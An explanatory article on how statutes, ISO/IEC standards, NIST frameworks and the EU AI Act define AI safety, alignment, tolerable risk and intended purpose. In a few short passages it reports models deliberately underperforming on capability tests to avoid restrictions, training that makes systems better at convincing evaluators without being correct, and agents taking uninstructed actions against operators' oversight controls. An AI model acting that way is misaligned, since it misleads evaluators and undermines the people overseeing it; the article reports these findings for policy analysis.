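# How laws, standards and regulations define AI safety, alignment and intended behavior

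## What a legal definition does, and what researchers mean by safety and alignment

AI regulation consists of the statutes, agency rules, executive orders and technical standards that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Governments relied mainly on voluntary principles until late 2022, when the spread of chatbots and image generators pushed them towards binding law. Most of these texts aim to make AI safe, but the meaning of "safe" varies among them. Few mention alignment, the researchers' term for whether a system pursues what people intend. The company that builds a system usually decides its intended behavior, meaning what the system is supposed to do.

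### How a definition works in law

An operative definition in a legal text explains a word, as a dictionary definition does, but it also determines who must comply with a rule, what they must do and which acts break it.

The wording of a legal definition can decide which businesses a rule covers, as California's privacy rules show. The state's Civil Code directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to regulate businesses' use of automated decision-making technology but doesn't define the term. In September 2025 the agency defined it as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making. A business that keeps a human involved is not covered, so the agency also had to define involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the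 decision. The rule therefore applies to a lender whose clerk approves every computer-generated score unread, but not to one whose clerk weighs the score and can overrule it. In *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), Aspen Digital's handbook of legal definitions, Rashida Richardson interprets this detail as an attempt to rule out the common excuses for noncompliance.

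The definition of AI may matter less than the terms around it. In the same handbook, Nicholas Garcia observes that companion terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "high-risk system" often determine who has a duty. He adds that some laws need no definition of AI because they target discrimination or unsafe products regardless of the tool involved.

### Which texts bind, and whom

The same words carry different weight in different kinds of text.

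| Text | Who writes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (in the EU, often a "regulation") | A legislature | Binds everyone in its scope, usually with penalties |
| Recital | The legislature, in a preamble | Helps courts interpret the articles; creates no duty |
| Guidance | A regulator | Explains how the regulator reads the statute; courts may read it differently |
| Voluntary framework | A government body or industry group | None by itself |
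| Technical standard | A standards body | None by itself; gains force through a contract or a law that refers to it |
| Executive order | A president | Binds federal officials; reaches companies only through powers the president already has |
| Bill | One or more legislators | None until it becomes law |

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, classifies binding texts as hard law and voluntary ones as soft law. It warns that people who mistake soft law for hard law may trust products that no enforceable rule covers. The United Kingdom's 2023 "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" and the EU AI Act are both called regulation, but only the EU Act imposes binding requirements, backed by fines.

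Soft law can gain legal effect when a statute refers to it. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a safe harbor, a form of legal protection, to organizations that follow a recognized framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the standard ISO/IEC 42001. This gave companies a legal reason to follow frameworks written outside the legislature.

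Guidance has the advantage of being easy to change. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines, including a numerical threshold, on which models count as "general-purpose" under the AI Act. Stan Adams notes in the handbook that the Commission can revise the number without amending the Act, but that this gives companies less certainty. American agencies have had less room to interpret statutes since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court accepted that a statute may expressly delegate the meaning of a term, so Garcia goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. But if Congress uses a vague word without delegating its meaning, courts now have the final say on what it means.

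Executive orders have limited reach and are easy to reverse. An order instructs officials within the executive branch to take or stop some action, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page on a 2025 order about AI exports. Orders typically end with clauses requiring agencies to act consistently with existing law and stating that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court against the government. Another 2025 order, on childhood cancer, contains such clauses in the text Ballotpedia reproduces. A president can issue an order without the legislature, and a successor can cancel it the same way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on very large training runs, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies it as hard law for that reason. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity does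 not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

An order can also change the vocabulary without changing the law. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of September 29, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In the AI industry, that term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, noted that existing legal definitions remained in place for the time being, so a company whose duties depended on a statutory definition of AI still had the same duties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. In early December,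 after the 60 days had passed, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using "AI" and that the meaning of the new term was still unclear.

### What researchers mean

Researchers have their own definitions of safety and alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a synthesis of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. Its glossary defines safety as the property of being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The alignment entry leaves open whose intentions count, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

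The glossary has no entry for intended behavior, but other entries use the idea. It defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and reliability as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions the system was designed for. It also doesn't quantify "unlikely". Anyone writing these definitions into law has to decide how unlikely the harm must be and whose intention the system should be judged against.

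Safety and alignment often go together, but an aligned system can still cause harm. Suppose a landlord buys a program that ranks applicants by expected profit, and it puts families with children at the bottom of every list. The program works as its builder and the landlord intended, but it harms those families. The same is true of deliberate misuse: a model that writes malware at a criminal's request is aligned with that user, though perhaps not with its developer, who may have meant it to refuse.

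A system can also depart from its makers' intent without harming anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that was consistent with its training but different from the one its makers intended. A law against harm would cover the landlord's program but not this agent, while a law requiring systems to do what their makers intend would cover only the agent.

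Checking for intended behavior is also difficult. In another experiment in the report, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. An inspector who relied on similar evaluators could approve such a system.

Some terms also change meaning between research and law. "Systemic risk", for example, has nearly opposite meanings in the report's glossary and the EU AI Act. In the glossary, systemic risks come from the way AI changes behavior, organizations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The glossary notes that in the Act, systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

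### Absolute, capability-relative and delegated definitions

An absolute definition sets its threshold in advance. For example, a hypothetical law might call a prescribing system unsafe if it recommends a wrong dose in more than 1 of 10,000 test cases. Anyone with the test can check compliance, and the threshold stays the same regardless of what AI can do. But a fixed threshold that is demanding at first can become trivial to meet within a few years, and a fixed test can miss dangers its drafters did not foresee.

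A capability-relative definition depends on what systems can do, such as "A model is high-risk if it finds software flaws faster than a professional tester." As AI improves, more models meet the definition without any amendment. If the definition compares models with other models instead of people, an unchanged system can stop meeting it when newer ones overtake it.

A legal definition based on a model's capabilities is only as reliable as the tests that measure them. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that higher scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. A law that restricts models according to their capabilities makes the same kind of information public for as long as it is in force.

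A delegated definition lets someone else, such as an agency, a standards body or the developer, decide what a term requires, as in "A system is safe if it performs as its maker's manual describes." Delegation brings in people who know the technology and can update the rule, but they also decide how strict it is. If the regulated company makes that decision, it can set a low standard for itself.

### Scope and standard

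Every rule has a scope, meaning the systems it covers, and a standard, meaning what those systems or their makers must do. Readers often conflate the two, but a text can define each differently. For example, a law with an absolute scope and a relative standard could cover every model above a fixed amount of training and require each one to be no more dangerous than models already on sale. A law with a relative scope and an absolute standard could cover any system that matches a human expert and require that an operator be able to stop it within ten seconds. California's SB 53 has an absolute scope but largely leaves the standard to the developer's own published plan, while the EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend heavily on the purpose that the provider specifies.

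The distinction matters most for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators use it mainly to set a law's scope, and whether a model is above or below a threshold doesn't establish whether it is safe. The thresholds are set in total floating-point operations, or FLOP. In places, both *Comparing Apples to Oranges* and Cavello and colleagues write "operations per second", which measures a computer's speed.

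A common rule of thumb estimates the total number of operations needed to train a language model as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model. On the same data, a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10^25, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A model with one trillion parameters takes about 10^26, the figure in both Executive Order 14110 and SB 53.

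Regulators like the measure because developers know how much compute they used, and because early research found that capability tended to rise with it. A high threshold also singles out wealthy companies and spares small ones. But Anna Lenhart, in the handbook, notes that better data, optimization and model design can raise capability without more compute, that a threshold may reward developers for staying just below it, and that bias and privacy violations occur in models of every size. Miranda Bogen adds that SB 53's count, which includes later fine-tuning, may still miss small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate their outputs) and the computing power a model uses while answering. The last gap seems serious because Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including using more computing power to produce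 each answer.

These objections are strong when compute is used to measure danger but weaker when it is used as a first filter, as in the Commission's guidelines. Under the guidelines, a model above 10^23 operations falls outside the definition if it lacks real generality, and the definition still covers a model below that threshold if it is general enough.

### Where definitions of AI come from

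Most texts must also define AI itself, and drafters usually adapt existing wording. Cavello and colleagues trace almost every legal definition, in force or proposed, to one of four families. "Artificial intelligence" comes from a 2018 US defense act, which lists five alternative descriptions, including a system "designed to think or act like a human". "AI system" comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, which in 2019 described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. "Automated decision system" comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that never passed, and covers systems based on their role in decisions rather than their technology. "General-purpose AI" comes from the EU AI Act and covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Drafters copy,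 trim and combine this wording, and can drop related terms that limited it in the original. Sometimes they cite a definition instead of copying it. President Trump's Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register (2025), uses the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and modeled on the OECD's. The OECD revised its definition in 2023, adding "content" to the list of outputs and replacing "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The US statute kept the older wording, so the executive order still describes AI as a system with human-defined objectives.

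## ISO standards and the NIST framework: safety as tolerable risk

Before anyone tried to define safety for AI, engineers were already using a definition from two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies and committees. The main voluntary texts on AI safety, including the framework from the US standards agency NIST, draw on ISO and IEC wording.

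### Safety as freedom from intolerable risk

ISO/IEC's Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (third edition, 2014), is written for people who draft other standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A product can therefore be safe even if it will injure some of its users, and the guide's first edition stated directly that "there can be no absolute safety".

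ISO and IEC regard the everyday sense of "safe", meaning protected from all hazards, as a misunderstanding. They advise standards writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a guarantee. Under this advice, "safe AI" is a poor label because it doesn't name the danger.

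The guide contains no numerical limit for tolerable risk. Drafters can derive the level from society's values, the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost-effectiveness. They also need to review the level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable, so a risk that people accept today can become intolerable once a safer design costs about the same.

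This definition prescribes a method and leaves the threshold for tolerable risk to whoever applies it. Sometimes this is the committee writing a standard for a particular product, which can assess the known hazards itself. In other cases, the manufacturer has to find the hazards and judge them.

### How an engineer applies it

The engineer first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones such as children, and anyone else the product could affect. The engineer then identifies the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses the supplier did not intend but could easily predict. The next steps are to list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce any intolerable risk to a tolerable level.

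Take a robot lawnmower with a camera, whose software stops the blade when it recognizes a person (all the figures here are invented). A child running onto the lawn is foreseeable even if the manual forbids it. Guide 51 breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding the harm. Suppose someone comes within reach of a working mower 20 times a year, the software misses the person in 1 case out of 10,000, and half of the people it misses fail to get out of the way. The expected number of serious cuts per mower per year is:

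20 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1/1,000

Among 100,000 mowers, that means 100 serious cuts a year. If the committee responsible for mowers has set the tolerable level at 1 in 100,000 per mower per year, the risk is 100 times too high. The engineer must reduce it in a fixed order: first by changing the design, then by adding protective devices, and last by adding warnings.

| Step | Effect | Serious cuts per mower per year | Total for 100,000 mowers |
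|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | None | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Short blades that fold back on contact | Only 1 contact in 20 causes a serious cut | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| A bumper that stops the blade | Prevents 9 out of 10 remaining cuts | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 |
| A warning in the manual | The engineer assumes no further reduction | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 |

The order reflects experience that design changes usually keep working, whereas guards can fail and owners may not follow instructions. The remaining risk of 1 in 200,000 is below the limit, so the mower is safe in the ISO sense with respect to serious cuts, even though one of the mowers will probably injure somebody about every two years. The engineer repeats the exercise for minor injuries, battery fires and other hazards, and checks that the new blades haven't created a new hazard.

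Whether the mower counts as safe depends on the limit as much as on the measurements. With a limit of 1 in 1,000,000, the same mower would be unsafe. The number of people at risk can matter too. If the company sold ten million mowers, the same risk per mower would mean 50 serious cuts a year. According to workshop slides from SFRP (2022), the French radiation protection society, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses different individual risk targets for chemicals that cause cancer, depending on how many people are exposed.

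For an AI product, the error rate is usually the least certain number. The figure of 1 missed person in 10,000 holds only for lawns, light and clothing like those in the tests, and a learned system can do much worse in other conditions.

### The vocabulary for AI

ISO and IEC have since published terms for software and AI. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 technical specification, is a vocabulary of trustworthiness, and NIST quotes its entries in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), establishes AI terminology for use in other standards. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for carmakers, covers "the safety of the intended functionality". Each of their definitions depends on a decision someone must make beforehand.

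| Term | Standard | Meaning | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | The conditions |
| Reliability | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | The requirements, time and conditions |
| Reliability | ISO/IEC 22989 | Consistent intended behavior and results | The intended behavior |
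| Controllability | ISO/IEC 22989 | A human or another external agent can intervene in the system's functioning | Who can intervene, and how |
| Safety of the intended functionality | ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from shortcomings in the intended function or its implementation | The function, and what counts as unreasonable |

The TS 5723 definition of "safe" doesn't mention tolerable risk, which makes it look stricter than Guide 51, but the phrase "under defined conditions" gives a company similar room for judgment. If the mower company defined its conditions as a lawn with no people on it, the original design would pass. Guide 51 prevents this by requiring drafters to consider foreseeable misuse.

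A system can also be reliable without being safe. A mower that cuts the grass perfectly every time is reliable, even if it throws stones at passers-by. The coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe would pass a reliability test as long as the given conditions kept the coin in its usual place. Controllability concerns whether someone can step in, so a system can be fully controllable and still do harm that nobody notices.

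ISO 26262, an earlier vehicle standard, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a sensor that stops sending data. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, which older vehicle standards left out. For example, a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians might fail to recognize someone crouching at dusk to pick up a bag. The camera, processor and software all work as designed, but the design isn't good enough for that scene.

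To find such cases, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. They deal with the known hazardous ones by improving the function or restricting where drivers can use it. They search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests, until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits AI more generally, because a learned system can make a dangerous mistake without any component failing. The approach still relies on engineers knowing what the function is supposed to do.

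### Why "intended" needs a specification

A tester can only count failures against a requirement. For automatic braking, a specification can list the speeds, distances and objects that the system must handle, and the tester can test the system on each. The ISO definition of validation, which NIST also quotes, likewise requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application".

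A general-purpose language model often has no such specification. Its developer trains it on a broad range of material, and customers decide how to use it. When a model summarizes a lease, for example, nobody has specified in advance which clauses the summary must contain. Leaving out the clause on pets is a serious failure if the tenant has a dog, but good editing otherwise.

If a product comes without instructions, Guide 51 bases its intended use on "generally understood patterns of usage". This works well for a kettle, but the patterns for a chatbot include homework, programming, medical questions and companionship, and they change quickly. Engineers can learn from these patterns what people will ask, but not which answers are correct.

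In practice, someone supplies the missing specification later. An insurer that builds a claims tool on a general-purpose model can write requirements for that tool and test it against them. The model's developer can publish its own rules for the model's conduct, which then serve as the specification, although the developer can change them. Testers can also use a benchmark instead, but the score covers only the tasks in the benchmark. NIST's account of robustness relies less on foreseen uses because it includes minimizing potential harm in unexpected settings, though someone still has to judge what counts as harm in those settings.

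ISO and IEC have begun to address alignment directly. In 2025 they circulated a draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 on generative AI (*Informationstechnik*, 2025). The draft describes AI alignment as "the endeavour of ensuring" that the use and outcomes of AI systems agree with "the values and expectations of humans and human-centric objectives". It treats "safety alignment" as the part of this work that builds safeguards into the system and its use.

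This wording would be hard to enforce. It describes an activity rather than a property of the system, so a company could be doing alignment work whatever the result. It doesn't identify whose values count when people disagree. It also covers users' conduct because it includes "use", so a model that follows a criminal's instructions would fall short of the draft's aim even if it is aligned with that user.

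The draft gives "foundation model" and "prompt" numbered definitions but puts alignment in a descriptive clause. Other standards commonly adopt numbered definitions by reference, so they would not automatically include the passage on alignment. The draft could still change. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), lists a publication date of March 2027.

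### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that want outside confirmation of their good practice often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard to specify requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organization uses to run its AI work. The standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Organizations must assess their AI risks, as well as the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals or society. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with annual audits.

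The certificate applies to the organization's processes and does not establish that any product is safe. If the mower company applied for one, the auditor would check whether it had a procedure for assessing risk, whether staff had followed it, and whether someone was responsible for acting on reports of injuries. The auditor would not measure how often the camera misses a child. Two companies with very different limits on serious cuts could both pass. Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or, in the EU, law.

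A certificate still has some value as evidence, because a company with no procedure for collecting injury reports is less likely to discover that its mower's camera fails at dusk. But a customer who wants to know whether the mower is safe needs the test results. The separate harmonised standards for the EU AI Act are meant to set product requirements.

### NIST's framework and its missing threshold

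NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for voluntary use by any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework organizes the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe". It takes its definition of "safe" from TS 5723 and adds practical measures, including realistic testing, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". The last of these comes close to a rule about intended behavior, but NIST doesn't specify who decides a system's intended functionality.

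NIST also declines to set a limit on risk. *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of its framework that covers risk tolerance, states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application, tolerances change as technology and norms change, and organizations have different priorities and resources. NIST says companies should follow any limits that a law, regulator or profession has already set. Where there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST likewise leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgment.

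In Guide 51, ISO and IEC base tolerable risk on the values of society, while NIST defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organization, or of another party working with AI, to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives". The two can differ when the harm falls on outsiders. The mower company may be ready to bear the cost of 100 injury claims a year, but that doesn't show that its customers' neighbors accept the injuries.

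The framework does contain one limit. If an AI system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST's examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and the presence of catastrophic risks. This limit is stronger than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 as Dhiman describes it. But the passage doesn't define "catastrophic", the organization decides when it has managed the risk sufficiently, and the framework is voluntary.

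NIST reports no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk and warns that laboratory results may differ from risks in real use. It also says that a human baseline for comparison is hard to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. It acknowledges that a risk management framework may not be ready for use where nobody can yet specify how much risk is tolerable.

Before NIST wrote the framework, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, raised alignment in comments to the agency. It quoted federal guidance on the danger that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", and urged NIST to cover catastrophic and existential risks. The final framework includes the sentence on catastrophic risk and the one on systems that deviate from intended functionality. But when NIST's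 *Executive Summary* (2023) mentions alignment with "intended aim and values", it is referring to people's decisions about AI, not the system's behavior.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

In July 2024 NIST published the Generative AI Profile, a companion text for systems that generate text, images and other content. The profile, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks that are specific to generative AI or made worse by it. They include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, confidently stated false content ("confabulation"), leaks of personal data, emotional dependence on chatbots, and copyright infringement. NIST links most of these risks, including privacy and environmental impacts, to its "safe" characteristic, so safety here covers far more than physical injury. Dhiman counts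 more than 200 suggested actions in the profile.

The profile makes the framework more concrete about hazards but does not set a threshold for tolerable risk. NIST built it around the "risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user". In the mower example, it gives the engineer a better list of things that might go wrong but does not specify how many injuries are acceptable.

Misalignment is not one of the 12 risks, although some entries touch on it. The entry on confabulation includes output that departs from the user's prompt, and the entry on information security covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that make a system behave in unintended ways. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was empirical evidence at the time, and excluded speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This meant that the list would date quickly. For example, NIST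 relied on research in which language models from 2024 and earlier gave would-be biological attackers little more help than a search engine.

### New NIST documents in 2025 and 2026

NIST is revising the main framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These deletions would not affect the definition of "safe" or the passage on risk tolerance. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The agency's retitled topic page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the framework under its original name despite the president's September order on vocabulary.

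A definition much closer to misalignment appeared in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary document from NIST's AI center (a successor to the US AI Safety Institute), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The document defines an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as one in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight.

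"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act as it did. If an agent transfers money because it followed instructions on a malicious web page, the three agencies treat the transfer as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. If the agent makes an unauthorized transfer on its own initiative while completing an unrelated task, the case can qualify. An attack on an AI system is a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident, because the system is the target and not the source of the problem.

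Unlike the definitions of safety in Guide 51 and TS 5723, this definition does not require harm or danger. The incident may take place entirely inside the company, during training or testing, and affect nobody else. The definition therefore covers some departures from intent that a law against harm would miss. The intent that counts is the operator's, including policies the operator never wrote down. This will cause disputes, because an operator can claim after an incident that it had an implicit policy. The definition also sets no threshold for "significant", and the agencies have left a scoring system for severity to future work.

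The definition covers only part of alignment. An agent that carries out a harmful order exactly as its operator intended doesn't cause a control incident, however badly it treats everyone else. The coin-collecting agent wouldn't cause one either, since going to the wrong place doesn't break any control.

Two NIST publications from November 2026 also deal with incidents and attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", which lists unintended actions separately from malfunctions. NIST (2026) invites comments until December 18 on a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and includes a glossary of security terms.

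### How a voluntary framework gains legal effect

States have given NIST's work legal effect mainly by offering an affirmative defense to companies that follow it. Such a defense lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts, even if the state has shown a violation. The safe harbor in Colorado's original AI Act gave this defense to companies that followed a recognized framework and also found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026.

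Texas took a similar approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. As enacted, the law protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. A company that keeps good records of its NIST work can use them as evidence of compliance with the attorney general, who enforces the act.

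Because the Texas law refers to the most recent version of the NIST profile, NIST can change the terms of a state defense by editing the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature. A president who directs NIST's edits can do the same. It is also unclear what complying with the profile means, since it is made up of suggestions. A court would have to decide how many of the roughly 200 suggested actions a company can skip, and whether a company complies if it sets a very lenient risk tolerance and then keeps to it.

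Even when no statute requires companies to follow NIST documents, a lawyer suing over negligence can argue that a careful company would have followed them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. Dhiman finds that US agencies and government buyers increasingly treat NIST's AI framework as an expected baseline.

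### Is "tolerable" an empty word?

A skeptic can object that the ISO definition is circular. A product is safe if its risk is tolerable, and its risk is tolerable if people accept it, so the definition seems to permit whatever a company can get away with. The IEC gives this objection some support when it notes, in a vocabulary entry on the safety of electrical energy storage systems, that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

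The usual reply is that any single limit would be too strict for some products and too lax for others. An error in 1 of every 1,000 answers would be fine for film recommendations but disastrous for drug doses. ISO and IEC point out that the same machine may need a stricter design for home use, because employers can train workers and require protective equipment, while a household often can't rely on either. Even without a numerical limit, the definition requires whoever applies it to look for hazards, consider foreseeable misuse, and try a safer design before printing a warning.

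This reply is convincing where someone other than the seller supplies the context, as a standards committee did for the mower and the regulator can in US banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). It begins with the system's "defined purpose and permitted use" and then classifies its risk. A general-purpose model that had no specification when the developer released it gets one when a bank uses it to decide on loans, and an examiner can question both the purpose and the risk rating.

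The reply is much weaker for the general-purpose model itself. Guide 51 lets engineers evaluate a risk by comparing a product with similar ones, but that offers little reassurance if all the leading models share a flaw. There is also no agreed way to determine what level of risk society accepts from a system with thousands of uses. Under NIST's framework, if no law or sector rule sets a limit, the developer chooses the tolerance, selects the tests and interprets the results, while other people may suffer much of the harm. NIST recommends documenting the remaining risk so that users know about it. This would also let outsiders challenge the developer's choice, but the recommendation is voluntary, like the rest of the framework.

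## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: the provider's intended purpose

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, writes much of the vocabulary of product safety into law. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems and requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI. General-purpose models fall under separate rules based on capabilities instead of risks, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

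The Act aims to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but Article 3, which defines 70 terms, does not define safety itself. The high-risk rules rely mainly on the system's "intended purpose". The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, decides that purpose.

### The definitions in Article 3

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

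The Act defines "risk" as Guide 51 does, but its high-risk rules cover risks to fundamental rights, such as equal treatment, as well as to health and safety.

The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A provider therefore can't claim after an accident that it intended a narrower use than it advertised. The Act still lets the provider define the system's purpose, because the provider writes all of these documents.

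"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider therefore has to consider that customers might let an AI agent operate its product.

The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The landlord's tenant-ranking program performs well by this definition, even though it harms families.

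The Omnibus changed only one of the definitions discussed here, "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Under the new wording, a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the provider determines that purpose. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

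In the robot lawnmower, the software that recognizes people has a safety function. The software that plans an efficient route does not, but it still counts as a safety component if a fault could send the mower into a playground. This second test depends on what a failure could cause, so the provider can't avoid it through careful wording. The mower is machinery, and under the Omnibus the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

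### How a product description sets the risk class

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

Suppose a company sells a CV-screening tool and writes in its instructions that the tool "ranks applications for office jobs against the employer's job description, for review by a recruiter." Annex III lists systems intended to analyze and filter job applications, so this description is enough to place the tool on the list, whatever its error rate. If the company sold the same code to a library for ranking articles by relevance, the tool would not be high-risk.

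Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that just converts CVs to a common format might qualify. The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, so it doesn't cover the company's ranking tool, which profiles applicants by scoring their suitability for a job.

Keeping a recruiter in charge doesn't change the tool's risk class either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say this is because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Under California's privacy rules, by contrast, real human involvement does exempt a business. The company also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting the tool into a harmless "reader" and a harmless "sorter".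 Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines assess split architectures as a whole to prevent circumvention.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can review the claim and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

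### The duties that follow

If the tool is high-risk, its provider must meet several requirements. Most of them refer to the tool's intended purpose, and most describe the required level with an adjective.

| Requirement | What the provider of the CV tool does | Words that set the level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identifies, estimates and reduces risks to applicants | "judged to be acceptable" |
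| Data (Article 10) | Trains and tests on applications like those the tool will rank | "sufficiently representative" |
| Instructions (Article 13) | States the purpose, accuracy and known risks | "concise, complete, correct and clear" |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Lets a recruiter understand, override and stop the tool | "appropriate and proportionate" |
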